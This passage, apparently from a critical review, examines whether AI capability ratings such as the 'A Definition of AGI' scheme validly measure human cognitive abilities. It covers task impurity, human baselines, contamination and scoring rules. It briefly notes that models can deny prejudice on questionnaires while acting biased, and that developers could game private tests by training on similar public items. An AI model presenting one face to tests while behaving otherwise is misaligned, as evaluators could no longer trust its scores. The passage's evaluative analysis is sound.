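Tests can also relate to each other as a theory predicts and still be poor guides to behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values. The models' scores were related as expected. For example, sexism and racism scores had a moderate correlation of 0.47, similar to that found in people.

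The researchers then gave the models related practical tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Their rankings on the questionnaires did not match their rankings on these tasks. For sexism and racism, models that gave less prejudiced answers on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in what they wrote or recommended.

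The comparison covered only 16 models, with one practical task for each trait. The questionnaires also ask about attitudes, and a model can learn to deny prejudice without changing how it writes letters. Ability tests are different, because a model can't solve a matrix puzzle by claiming to be good at puzzles. The result therefore doesn't show that ability scores are equally misleading, but it is a good reason not to treat correlations between tests as a substitute for checking what a system does outside them.

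Matching human answers is not enough to establish a human-like ability either. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* discusses Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its makers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of human thinking. But on one well-known decision task, ordinary language models given only a description of the task came close to Centaur's results. The paper calls inferring a human-like mechanism from human-level output the "ascription fallacy".

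Burnell and colleagues largely avoid this criticism because they make no claim about mechanism, but they would still have to show that success on their tasks extends to other tasks that require the same faculty.

### The choices between a theory and a rating

The independent origin of CHC theory does not validate the choices Hendrycks and colleagues made in adapting and weighting their tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 audit of AGI definitions, also counts the media, the memory conditions and the method of adding up points among those choices.

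The audit rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria. The scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues rates high for having a workable test, for breadth and for naming a reference group, but only partial for stability, because its builders could still change any of those choices. The high rating for a workable test means only that other people could repeat the procedure, not that an adapted test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person, a property psychologists call measurement invariance.

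The audit also records who wrote a definition, what interests they have, who certifies the results and who can revise the rules. In this scheme, the builders do the rating themselves. The audit found no outside verification and no published procedure for revisions. The wording of the general knowledge standard has changed, which is a small example of why revisions matter.

Hendrycks and colleagues have already made most of the other disclosures the audit asks for. J. E. Aguilera Briones wrote the audit and did all its scoring alone, and other raters might assign different marks. Disclosure lets other researchers test a label, but it can't show that the label is right.

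### Evidence that would support a label

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes that evaluators first write down what a label implies as a nomological network, a map of the relations a construct should have with tasks and with other constructs. For reasoning, they might predict a positive correlation with working memory and almost none with emotional intelligence. They then test many systems and compare the results with the map.

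Correlations across systems are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can mislead. Later models tend to be better at everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of five benchmarks. Removing that trend cut the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Models also share training data and ancestry, so 50 models may amount to far fewer independent cases.

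Evidence that a rating predicts performance outside the test is more persuasive. An evaluator could rate 30 systems on working memory, give them all the same long assignments, and see whether the ratings predict failures better than a general score does. The comparison with a general score is needed because a newer model will probably do better on both the working memory tests and the assignments. If the working memory rating doesn't improve the prediction, it has no practical advantage over the general score.

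Interventions could show whether a score depends on the ability it is labeled with, and Reynolds asks for ones that can tell rival explanations apart. For example, an evaluator could lengthen the list a system must hold in mind while keeping the words and instructions equally simple. If accuracy falls steadily with length, the task probably does draw on working memory. If accuracy drops only when the list is given as audio, the evaluator should suspect a problem with hearing instead. A developer could also alter a model so that it can hold less in mind, then check whether its working memory score falls while its vocabulary score does not.

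Evaluators also need to check the scoring instrument. In the framework behind *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026), an AI assessor scores language models on nine cognitive dimensions, giving six component judgments, supporting excerpts and a confidence score for each. The paper's premise is that a well-motivated construct does not guarantee a working instrument. For instance, an assessor that rewards fluent writing could distort reasoning scores even if reasoning were perfectly defined.

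When the results conflict with the map, either the tests or the map could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, and gives the example of a system that scores high on reasoning and low on working memory. GPT-5 fits this pattern to some extent, and suspecting the tests is reasonable in its case, given where it lost points. But a theory about correlations allows individual exceptions, so one uneven profile does not contradict it. Only a similar mismatch across many systems would count against the map.

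### The reply that a rough mapping can be refined

People who build these schemes can reply that a rough, open mapping of tasks to abilities is better than none. People already say that models reason and remember, and without a published mapping they mean different things by those words. With one, critics can point to a particular task and say that its label is wrong. Freiesleben criticises current benchmarks but makes a similar case for starting from CHC theory. He argues that the theory is mature and keeps words such as "reasoning" close to their ordinary meaning, and that researchers can revise it if machines turn out to be organised differently.

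Salaudeen and colleagues also give the builders some support, arguing that an imperfect measure can still support a narrower claim and that validation has no final step. Psychologists are still improving human intelligence tests after more than a century of work, so requiring complete evidence before anyone publishes a rating would set a higher standard than human testing has met.

This is a good argument for publishing a provisional scheme, but it gives less support to the labels in it. Builders can refine a mapping only if they collect evidence that could show it to be wrong. When the publisher of the Wechsler test moved Arithmetic from working memory to fluid reasoning, researchers could check the new placement against many children's scores. Hendrycks and colleagues have published profiles of two systems, too few to estimate a correlation.

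Freiesleben points out that more data should be easier to get from machines than from people, because an evaluator can give one model far more tests than one person would sit through. This is true of benchmarks that a computer can score, but less so of a scheme that leaves much of the judgment to a human grader, who would have to assess 47 narrow abilities for every model in the sample.

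## Whether one task can stand for one ability

*A Definition of AGI* tests many of its 47 abilities with a single kind of task each, so a system can lose the points for one ability because it lacks another. Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied executive functions, the control processes people use to switch between tasks, update what they hold in mind or suppress a habitual response.

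### Where the idea of task impurity comes from

Executive functions control other abilities, so every score on an executive task reflects those abilities too. For example, a person can't show that they can suppress a habit without also seeing, reading or speaking. Paul Burgess and others described this as the task impurity problem in 1997. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) concludes that a low score on one executive test does not necessarily mean weak executive functioning. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* gives the example of a task in which people report whether a location matches the one shown a few steps earlier. Someone might do badly on it because of poor executive control in general, poor updating in particular, or trouble processing locations.

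Well-known tests have the same weakness, including the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is the basis for the adaptation point in *A Definition of AGI*. Miyake and colleagues list five abilities that researchers had taken the test to measure, including inhibition and problem solving, and note that nobody had tested these interpretations independently. When they gave it to 137 students, the results related most strongly to the ability to shift between tasks.

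In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick distinguishes construct-irrelevant demands that lower a score from those that raise it. Irrelevant difficulty lowers a score, as when a history test uses passages that poor readers can't follow. Irrelevant easiness raises it, as when a reading test uses a passage that some examinees already know. Messick adds that what counts as irrelevant depends on the claim being made. Poor eyesight is irrelevant to whether a system can do induction, but relevant to whether it can inspect parts on a production line.

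### How the demands change when a machine takes the test

Nearly every human examinee can see the page and say a sentence aloud. A machine may lack such an ability, or may meet the task's demand for it in a quite different way. Four tasks from Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this.

One item asks how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". A person sees the letters, but a language model receives the word as one or more tokens, chunks of text that it handles as numbers, and a token's number doesn't reveal its spelling. The model must have learned the spelling during training to count the letters. Hendrycks and colleagues link GPT-4's weakness here partly to trouble with tokens. GPT-4 got no credit for letters but two of the three points for reading comprehension, so the zero is hardly evidence that it couldn't read. Another item asks which letter is facing the correct way. Testing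 in this domain uses text only, so the model can't see which way a letter faces.

Half of the credit for auditory working memory depends on restyling speech. The system says that it spilled its coffee and that today is not its day, then repeats this with a sigh between the two sentences. The hard part is controlling the voice, since two short sentences are easy to remember, so a system with a perfect memory but one fixed voice would fail.

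The image-editing task under visual working memory has a similar problem. A system that can't generate images fails it no matter how well it remembers what it saw, and also loses the points for image generation under visual processing.

The last of the four is digit-symbol substitution, in which the examinee uses a key to match shapes with numbers. Tests for people set a time limit and treat the score as a measure of processing speed. Hendrycks and colleagues list the task under visual reasoning and give no time limit. Without a limit, most adults would get nearly everything right, while a model that confuses small shapes would fail. A task that measures processing speed in people can therefore measure visual perception in a model.

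Turning a task into text also changes it. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 psychological tasks for 54 open-weight models. One was the Stroop task, in which a person sees a word such as "red" printed in blue and has to name the ink colour. In the text version a written colour label replaces the ink, so the model has to choose between two words. When the two conflicted, the models' average accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, compared with a fall from 98% to 93% in people. The models' larger drop may show poor inhibition, or only confusion about which word to report. Nobody tested people on the text versions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the adaptation from a difference between people and models.

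### Experiments that vary one demand at a time

A better experiment keeps the problem the same and changes one demand. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) compares models on 500 mathematics problems presented as text and as images of that text. Every model did worse with the images. In a control, the models first extracted the text from each image and then solved the problem from that text. The control showed that the models could read the problems, and their scores on the original text showed that they could solve them, but they did worse when they had to do both at once.

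*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) suggests that models do worse on image versions of a task because they are much less likely to reason step by step when the input is visual. Training a model on its own text reasoning paired with images substantially narrowed the gap. *TokenSwap* (2026) reports an average gap between text and image versions of about 10 percentage points for models that reason at length, and often more than 15 for others. More computing power in training helped only a little.

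The evidence on matrix puzzles is less clear. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models 140 drawn puzzles and 200 text puzzles made of letters and strings. The models did better on the text puzzles, whereas people did better on the drawn ones, with 81% correct in an earlier study against 43–44% on the text puzzles in a pilot with nine people. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the models did worse on the drawn puzzles because of a weakness in the models, not because those puzzles are harder.

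I don't think the puzzles can show that, because the text puzzles weren't descriptions of the drawn ones. The comparison changes the difficulty along with the format. A model that beats people on the text puzzles may do so partly because people find the format awkward.

Their spatial memory test is better matched. The examinee opens boxes to find hidden tokens, guided by a picture, text or both. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 with the picture alone to 0.99 with text added, although the text contained no new information. The format made no significant difference for the 11 people who took the test.

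Changing the answer format can matter as much as changing the input. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the same text puzzles with eight options and with a free answer:

| Examinee | Choosing from eight options | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 55.5% |
| Nine people | 43% | 44% |

GPT-5 and Claude look about equal at induction when the puzzles come with answer options, but their scores are 22 points apart without the options. That gap is too large to be due to chance on 200 puzzles.

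Presenting a puzzle as text adds demands of its own. ARC puzzles, the family that includes ARC-AGI-2, consist of coloured grids. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) explains that when a grid becomes text, two cells that touch vertically can end up dozens of tokens apart, so patterns across rows are hard to find. An image preserves the grid's shape, but models misjudge which cell holds which value. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which three models had to state the rule in words and produce the finished grid, with the puzzles shown as text and as images. Researchers then classified the rules by hand. A grader who has both the rule and the grid can spot a system that found the rule but miscoloured a cell, or one that got the grid right with a rule that happened to fit.

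A control can also show that a task measures something very different from the ability it is assigned to. In one *CogBattery* task, models classified strings of letters and then placed a low or high bet on each answer, which should show whether they can tell when they are right. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, classified nearly 87% of the strings correctly and always bet low. Hou and colleagues then repeated the task with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels. Thirty of the 51 models in the repeat chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for, so their bets mostly reflected a preference for that letter.

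### Failing an able system and passing a lucky one

An evaluator who relied on those bets would fail most of the models on metacognition, perhaps unfairly. On a separate set of general knowledge questions, Hou and colleagues measured how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence scored 0.57 and people's scored 0.71. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options scored 0.76, in the 41 models with enough data. The models therefore contained information about whether their answers were right but did not report it well. Hou and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the models use that information to control their behaviour.

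The opposite error is to pass a system that reached the answer without using the ability. In a word-learning task from the same study, models recalled 13.5 of 16 words after the first presentation, while people recalled 7.2. The models did better because the list stayed in their input, so they were reading the words rather than remembering them.

A system can have the ability a task is meant to test even if it solves the task in an unintended way. Burnell and colleagues disregard mechanism, so they would have to accept that a system can do induction if it solves drawn puzzles by first turning them into text, provided this works on puzzles it hasn't seen. A system shouldn't be credited with the ability if its method works only on the test, as memorising answers does.

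Which error is worse depends on how people use the rating. An undeserved pass is worse for an employer deciding whether to rely on a system, but an undeserved fail is worse for someone judging how dangerous a system could be, because a skill the system seemed to lack may appear as soon as a user changes the format.

### Three remedies and their limits

One remedy is to use a mix of tasks, as Burnell and colleagues ask, because the effects of demands other than the target ability should partly cancel out in the average. Suppose half of the variation in each task's scores across systems comes from the target ability and half from other demands. If those other demands are unrelated across four tasks, the ability accounts for 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/4), or 80%, of the variation in the average score. But if half of the variation from other demands is common to all four tasks, perhaps because they all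 use images, the share is only about 62%. Adding more such tasks can't raise the share above 67%.

Averaging also treats impurities that make tasks harder the same way as impurities that make them easier. A system's best score is better evidence of its ability than the average if the impurities only make tasks harder, and its worst score is better evidence if they only make tasks easier. So an evaluator needs some idea of which is happening before combining scores.

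Another remedy is to subtract performance on a control task, which *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control* describes as the experimental answer to task impurity. In the Stroop task, the researcher subtracts performance when word and colour agree from performance when they conflict, which should remove the effects of seeing and speaking.

Subtraction can remove too much. For two scores with the same reliability *r* and the same spread, which correlate at *c*, the reliability of the difference is

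(*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If two scores each have a reliability of *r* = 0.9 and correlate at *c* = 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5, so half of its variation is noise. Even when the noise is manageable, differences from different tasks may not measure the same ability. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* reports that difference scores from four tasks meant to measure inhibition did not share a common factor.

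Evaluators can reduce noise in a machine's scores by running it many times, but subtraction also assumes that the demands of a task add up. That assumption failed in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, where the models could read and reason separately but lost accuracy when they had to do both, so no reading test would have given the right amount to subtract.

The subtraction can also remove the ability being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues give a point for naming facility, the speed of naming common things, if the Stroop effect is under 90 milliseconds. The Stroop effect is the extra time that conflicting words take, so a system that names everything slowly could pass.

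Miyake and colleagues used a third remedy, latent variables. For each function, they chose several tasks that had little else in common and statistically estimated what the scores on those tasks shared. The three resulting functions were moderately correlated but clearly separate.

Later studies of people have given less clear results. *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control* reports no satisfactory inhibition factor, and 77–95% of the variation in the tasks was unexplained. *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, a review of 46 samples and 9,756 people, found that the most commonly accepted model differed with the age of the people tested.

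Latent variables also require many comparable examinees. Hou and colleagues had 54 models, but these came from only 23 families. Two working memory tasks that correlated at 0.32 in people correlated at 0.08 in the models. They also checked whether a model's scores on related tasks, such as other memory tasks, helped predict its score on a given task better than its general level alone. The gain was about 3%, which could have been chance, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. The models may still have the abilities, since the text versions of the tasks may measure them poorly, but this method can't yet extract a purer working memory score from those tasks.

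### What would settle the matter for one task

For most ratings, a direct experiment on the system is more practical than waiting for hundreds of comparable models. With drawn matrix puzzles, the evaluator would ask the system to describe each drawing, then to solve the puzzle from a correct description, and finally to solve the drawing itself. Each pattern of results points to a different explanation:

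| Describes the drawings | Solves from a description | Solves the drawings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It can do induction, unless it has a shortcut |
| No | Yes | No | It can do induction but misreads the images |
| Yes | Yes | No | It has both abilities but doesn't combine them |
| Yes | No | No | It probably can't do induction |

To look for shortcuts, the evaluator would use new puzzles with unfamiliar symbols, remove the answer options and ask for the rule. The evaluator would then vary the difficulty, expecting accuracy to fall as the number of rules rises and to hold steady when only the clutter in the drawing increases. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar way to add an irrelevant demand, which is to keep the problem the same but also have the model remember three words, count how often "the" appears, or multiply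 34 by 26. If such an extra task lowers the score as much as an extra rule does, the score depends heavily on something other than induction. The evaluator should also give every version to people, to learn whether a change makes the puzzle harder for everyone.

Some tasks would be easier to replace than to repair. To test auditory memory without requiring any acting, an evaluator could play a list of words and let the system type them back in reverse order. Letter counting needs only a small change. The evaluator can type "raspberry" with a space between the letters, which usually gives the model one token per letter. If the model now finds three r's but couldn't before, it can count but lacked the spelling.

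## Whether existing machine learning benchmarks can serve as ability tests

Writing good tasks for 47 abilities is slow and expensive, and machine learning researchers have already published large sets of questions on reasoning, planning, speech and other skills. Builders of rating schemes therefore often use a repurposed benchmark, an existing dataset reused as an indicator task for a human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues set a required score for each of 28 such datasets.

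Existing benchmarks are convenient to reuse because a computer can usually grade the answers, other people have already run many models on the questions, and the original paper often includes a human score. There are also many of them. *GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) combines 12 logic datasets into a single platform with 72,848 questions. Some benchmarks began as tests for people, such as LogiQA, whose questions come from China's civil service examination.

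The benchmarks are spread unevenly across abilities, though. In the scheme, the nine tasks for long-term memory storage have no dataset, and auditory processing has only one. The table shows eight of the benchmarks. Its last column is based on the points that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 in 2025. "Probably" marks benchmarks that are sufficient but not necessary to earn the credit, so the points could rest on other evidence.

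| Ability | Benchmark | What the system has to do | Required score | Did GPT-5 reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | PIQA | Choose the sensible way to do something with everyday objects | Above 85% | Yes |
| Sentence comprehension | WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | Above 85% | Probably |
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | Answer multiple-choice logic questions | 86% | Probably |
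| Theory of mind | FANToM | Keep track of who knows what in a conversation | 87.5% | Yes |
| Planning | PlanBench (BlocksWorld) | Plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks | 90% | Yes |
| Spatial navigation memory | VSI-Bench | Answer questions about a place seen on video | Above 80% | Unclear |
| Avoiding made-up facts | SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions without a search tool | Under 5% made up | No |
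| Speech recognition | LibriSpeech | Transcribe recordings of audiobooks | Word error rate under 5.83% (clean) and 12.69% (noisy) | Yes, both |

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words spoken, so 5.83% is about one mistake in every 17 words.

### Where the human-level figures come from

Hendrycks and colleagues use the label "human-level" for the required scores on LogiQA, FANToM and LibriSpeech, and for 85.4% on ToMBench, which, like FANToM, tests theory of mind. Most of the groups behind these figures were very small, although the label suggests a measured sample of people.

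The 86% pass mark for LogiQA comes from the paper that introduced the dataset, *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020). It is the average score of three postgraduate students on 500 randomly chosen questions. With only three people, the average depends heavily on who they were. If postgraduates' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, which is an invented figure, the average of three would typically miss the true average by 8/√3, or nearly 5 points, so the pass mark could easily have been 82% or 90%.

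The students also took the original LogiQA, while the scheme uses its successor, LogiQA 2.0. *GLoRE* lists the same 86% human average for LogiQA 2.0, so the old figure seems to have been reused without testing new people. For ReClor, a set of logic questions from the American law school admission test, *GLoRE* lists a human average of only 63%. If Hendrycks and colleagues had picked ReClor to represent deduction, "human-level" would have been 23 points lower.

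The FANToM figure has a different problem, which is its small sample. In *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), characters leave a conversation and miss part of it. For example, Kailey goes to get coffee while the others discuss Linda's new golden retriever, and the system has to say what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The right answer is that Kailey doesn't know. Several questions about the same piece of information make up a set, and the 87.5% is the share of sets in which a person answered every question correctly. Eleven student volunteers answered 32 sets between them, with one person on each, so 87.5% means 28 sets. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 95%.

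The people also had an easier task than the models. They answered three questions per set, because the researchers thought the yes/no questions would be redundant for people, while a model had to get the yes/no questions right too. An evaluator who used a less strict score could reach the opposite verdict on a system. GPT-4 versions from 2023 answered every question correctly in at most 26.6% of sets, but one of them scored 91.5 on the yes/no questions about who had access to a piece of information. Hendrycks and colleagues ask only for "an accuracy level" of 87.5% and don't specify which score they mean.

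The paper credits its example of a theory of mind question, a story about Mary and the mouldy Pringles, to FANToM. But the story is only two sentences long, and even the short FANToM conversations average about 14 turns. A grader who writes new questions like the Pringles one can't use FANToM's 87.5% as the human level for them.

*ToMBench* (2024) took its human baseline from a somewhat larger group, 20 native graduate students who were each paid $15 and together completed the Chinese version. The researchers also used this baseline for the English version, citing earlier findings that language and culture make no significant difference to such tasks.

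Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which people the LibriSpeech figures come from. The same two numbers appear in the 2015 paper on Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, whose researchers had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk transcribe the recordings. These workers were not professional transcribers, and nothing suggests they were representative of well-educated adults. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe noisy audio as including traffic, pub noise and several people talking, but the noisy half of the test, like the rest of LibriSpeech, comes from audiobooks, so a system could get full marks without being tested in those conditions.

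The pass marks may still be roughly right, since graduate students are a plausible stand-in for well-educated adults, if anything a demanding one. But the figures don't support claims about percentiles, and a system that scores 84% on LogiQA isn't clearly below human level.

Some tests have better data on human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the top score of 5 on Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary school students take after college-level courses, as evidence of knowledge in science, social science and history. They note that a 5 often means roughly the 80th percentile or better among test-takers. Those test-takers are a selected group, but a very large one. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar approach to logic, in which researchers collected questions from many exams and took human accuracy rates from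 statistics compiled afterward.

### What the benchmarks reward

Even if a benchmark had good human scores, it might not measure the ability it claims to measure. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to check this in *Benchmark Profiling* by deliberately damaging models. They started with ten abilities, based partly on CHC theory: analogical, inductive, deductive, quantitative, spatial, temporal, and commonsense and causal reasoning, plus recall of a given text, recall of stored knowledge, and understanding how things in a passage are related.

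For each ability, a language model wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers used these to estimate how much each of a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, mattered for answering them. The estimate multiplies the parameter by the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error would change if the parameter changed. They then set the top 1% or so to zero, leaving alone the parts of the model that relate words to one another, because damage there made the model incoherent. Finally, they ran the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks and calculated an impact score:

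impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score)

An impact of 1 means the damage wiped out everything the model could do beyond guessing, and 0 means it made no difference.

GSM8K, which *A Definition of AGI* uses to award arithmetic points, illustrates the method. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 77.3% before any damage. Its score fell to 74.2% when the researchers damaged quantitative reasoning and to 73.5% when they instead damaged recall of a given text. Since chance is zero on this test, the impacts are about 0.04 and 0.05. Damaging quantitative reasoning, the ability GSM8K is supposed to test, therefore had no more effect than damaging recall of the text, though both effects are small.

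Most of the ten benchmarks drew on several abilities, and even WinoGrande, which had the narrowest profile, drew on more than one. LogiQA depended most on temporal reasoning and on commonsense and causal reasoning, and only modestly on deduction, which is a problem for a scheme that uses it as the deduction test.

The result is plausible given the questions. In one that Hendrycks and colleagues reprint, David knows Mr. Zhang's friend Jack, and Jack knows David's friend Ms. Lin. Everyone who knows Ms. Lin is from Shanghai, and the examinee has to conclude that David is from Shanghai. This follows only if friends know each other, which the question never states. Other items in the original dataset require the examinee to decide whether lollipops or bumper cars fit a definition of children's products.

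Still, the method has weaknesses. Ten human experts matched the generated questions to the intended abilities 92% of the time, but their agreement doesn't show that the damaged parameters serve only those abilities. The researchers also report that damaging some abilities raised LogiQA accuracy by one or two percentage points, and suggest that irrelevant skills distract the model. On LogiQA's original test set of 867 questions, that would be 9 to 17 more correct answers, which could be due to chance.

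The three models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may solve the same questions differently. Profiles of the same benchmark from different models had an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers take this as broad agreement, but two unrelated profiles would often score above 0.5 if each spread over many abilities. The study is good evidence that a label such as "logic" is too simple for a benchmark, but weaker evidence that a benchmark tests any particular mixture of abilities.

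### Leaked questions, wrong answers and passed tests

Contamination is a risk for LogiQA because its questions come from exam papers on an official website and the dataset is free to download.

One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on old and new questions. Liu, Teng and colleagues built LogiQA22 from the 2022 civil service examinations. GPT-4 scored 72% on LogiQA 2.0 but only 58% on the newer questions, as would be expected if it had seen the older ones. But RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model that the researchers trained on the LogiQA training set, also fell, from 49% to 33%. RoBERTa is unlikely to have memorised the test answers, so the new questions may have been harder or of a different kind, which could also explain GPT-4's drop. The results for QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, are more reassuring, at 85.7% on the old questions and 86.3% on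 the new ones.

Under the 86% rule, QwQ-32B would narrowly fail on LogiQA 2.0 and narrowly pass on LogiQA22, so whether it passes depends on which dataset the evaluator uses. The way the evaluator runs the test could easily change the score by more than the difference between those two results. Across all 12 datasets in *GLoRE*, GPT-4's average rose from 66% to 76% when the prompt included five worked examples. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how many examples a grader may give on LogiQA.

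Wrong answer keys can be hard to spot because a capable system that disagrees with one looks mistaken. In FANToM, language models wrote the conversations and the belief answers. Human checkers marked about 8.6% of the question sets as erroneous, and the researchers removed them. Not every dataset gets such a check. For about 5% of the questions in LogiQA, none of the three postgraduates tested chose the answer in the key. Those questions may be very hard, or some of the keys may be wrong, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

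Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter most when the pass mark is strict. If 3% of the answers in SimpleQA's key were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would appear to fabricate 3% of its answers, leaving only 2 percentage points under the 5% limit for real mistakes. Unlike a fixed pass mark, one based on people's scores partly corrects for this, because the errors lower their scores too.

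Benchmarks also stop being informative once every leading system passes. The best model on LogiQA scored 35% in 2020, and by 2025 QwQ-32B was within a point of the human score. GPT-4's best score on FANToM was 26.6% in 2023, and GPT-5 passed the benchmark two years later. PIQA was easy even sooner, since GPT-4 already had full marks for commonsense.

Based on the table, GPT-5 met or probably met the requirement on six of the eight benchmarks in 2025. Leading systems have improved a great deal since then, so they very likely pass the same six. Only VSI-Bench and SimpleQA might still distinguish between leading systems, and we can't tell from GPT-5's 2025 results whether the newest models pass those too.

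A saturated benchmark still works if its only purpose is to check for a basic ability, just as an eye test is still good when most adults pass it. But when all systems pass, researchers can no longer use the scores to check the test itself, for example by seeing whether systems that do better on it also do better elsewhere.

### Necessary evidence or private tests

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly treat results on public datasets as necessary but not sufficient evidence of an ability, and say graders should also write new questions. Burnell and colleagues want the questions to be private from the start.

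A good argument for the weaker requirement is that a leaked test can still expose a missing ability. In the invented example below, an evaluator initially thinks a system is equally likely to have or lack an ability. The leak makes the test much easier to pass for a system that lacks the ability.

| Questions | Systems with the ability that pass | Systems without it that pass | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance of the ability after a fail |
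|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Leaked | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |

Public benchmarks are reasonable for ruling abilities out. If a system fails one, the evaluator can be fairly confident that it lacks the ability, as long as the answer keys are sound and the failure doesn't come from some unrelated demand of the task. The evaluator learns very little from a pass.

The defence is weaker when the benchmark is used to award credit, as LogiQA is for deduction. The credit then depends entirely on the follow-up checks, and rephrased questions only catch a model that has memorised particular items. FANToM shows that a model can score well on items it has never seen. The paper trained Flan-T5 on some of the conversations and tested it on conversations about other topics. The model matched or beat people on individual question types. It fell behind only when it had to answer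 all the related questions in a set consistently, scoring 53.7% against 87.5% for people.

Developers could use the same trick on a private test with the same kinds of question, by training on public questions that resemble the private ones. Keeping the test private also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the answer key, and it doesn't make a human score based on three postgraduates more reliable.

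Private or new questions are therefore the better standard for giving a model credit, provided that they also vary in format. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this for induction and keep their own matrix puzzles private. For deduction, annual examinations might supply much of the necessary test material at little cost. Examiners write new questions every year, and many people take the exams under supervision. An evaluator who tested a model soon after an exam, before the questions could enter its training data, would have new questions and a real distribution of human scores to compare it with.

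## Where the pass mark lies and how credit is divided

When a system scores, for example, 84% on a set of logic questions, an evaluator has to decide how much credit that score earns. Hendrycks and colleagues decide this separately for each ability, using several rules. They give reasons for a few of the rules but for very few of the pass marks.

### How scores become points

| Rule | Example | Possible points |
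|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Commonsense: above 85% on PIQA and above 80% on a test of everyday moral judgment | 0 or 2 |
| Capped credit | Social science: top exam scores in any two of five subjects earn full marks | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Two levels | Algebra: problems from a college entrance exam, then competition problems | 0, 1 or 2 |
| One task or all | Image and video perception: proficiency at one of five tasks, or at all five | 0, 2 or 4 |
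| Percentile bands | Matrix puzzles described in words: below the 50th percentile, from the 50th, from the 90th | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Match a typical adult | Simple reaction time: at least as fast as the average well-educated adult | 0 or 1 |

Hendrycks and colleagues cap the knowledge subjects because they want to test for appreciable knowledge of an area, not knowledge of every subject in it. But the number of subjects varies, so the cap is easier to reach in some areas than in others. A system with an even chance of a top score in each subject would get full marks 50% of the time in science, which has three subjects, 69% of the time in history, which has four, and 81% of the time in social science, which has five.

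For perception, a system gets two points if it is proficient at one to four of the five tasks. GPT-5 got two points, so readers can't tell which number in that range it reached.

Under the matrix-puzzle rule, the team averages the system's percentiles on the two private sets of puzzles before applying the bands. A system at the 99th percentile on one set and the 80th on the other averages 89.5 and earns one point, while a system at the 90th on both earns two. But percentiles are not evenly spaced. On a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 80th is 0.84 above it. The average of those distances corresponds to about the 94th percentile, so averaging the underlying scores would have earned the first system two points as well.

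### Tests that settle only half the question

Passing some of the benchmarks, such as LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, is sufficient but not necessary for credit, so a system that falls short can still earn the points on other evidence. Passing others, such as FANToM for theory of mind, is necessary but not sufficient.

When an ability has necessary tests but no sufficient one, the pass mark is unclear. For theory of mind, Hendrycks and colleagues name two benchmarks, FANToM and ToMBench, and describe both as necessary. A system that passes both has met every stated requirement but still isn't guaranteed the points. The two benchmarks named for planning are also only necessary. GPT-5 got full credit for both abilities, so the graders presumably judged that it could do the tasks, but they don't say how many further questions they asked or how many it got right. In practice, the grader's opinion decides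 these three points. A short rule would make the pass mark clear, for example a required score on 50 new questions.

### How educational testers set a pass mark

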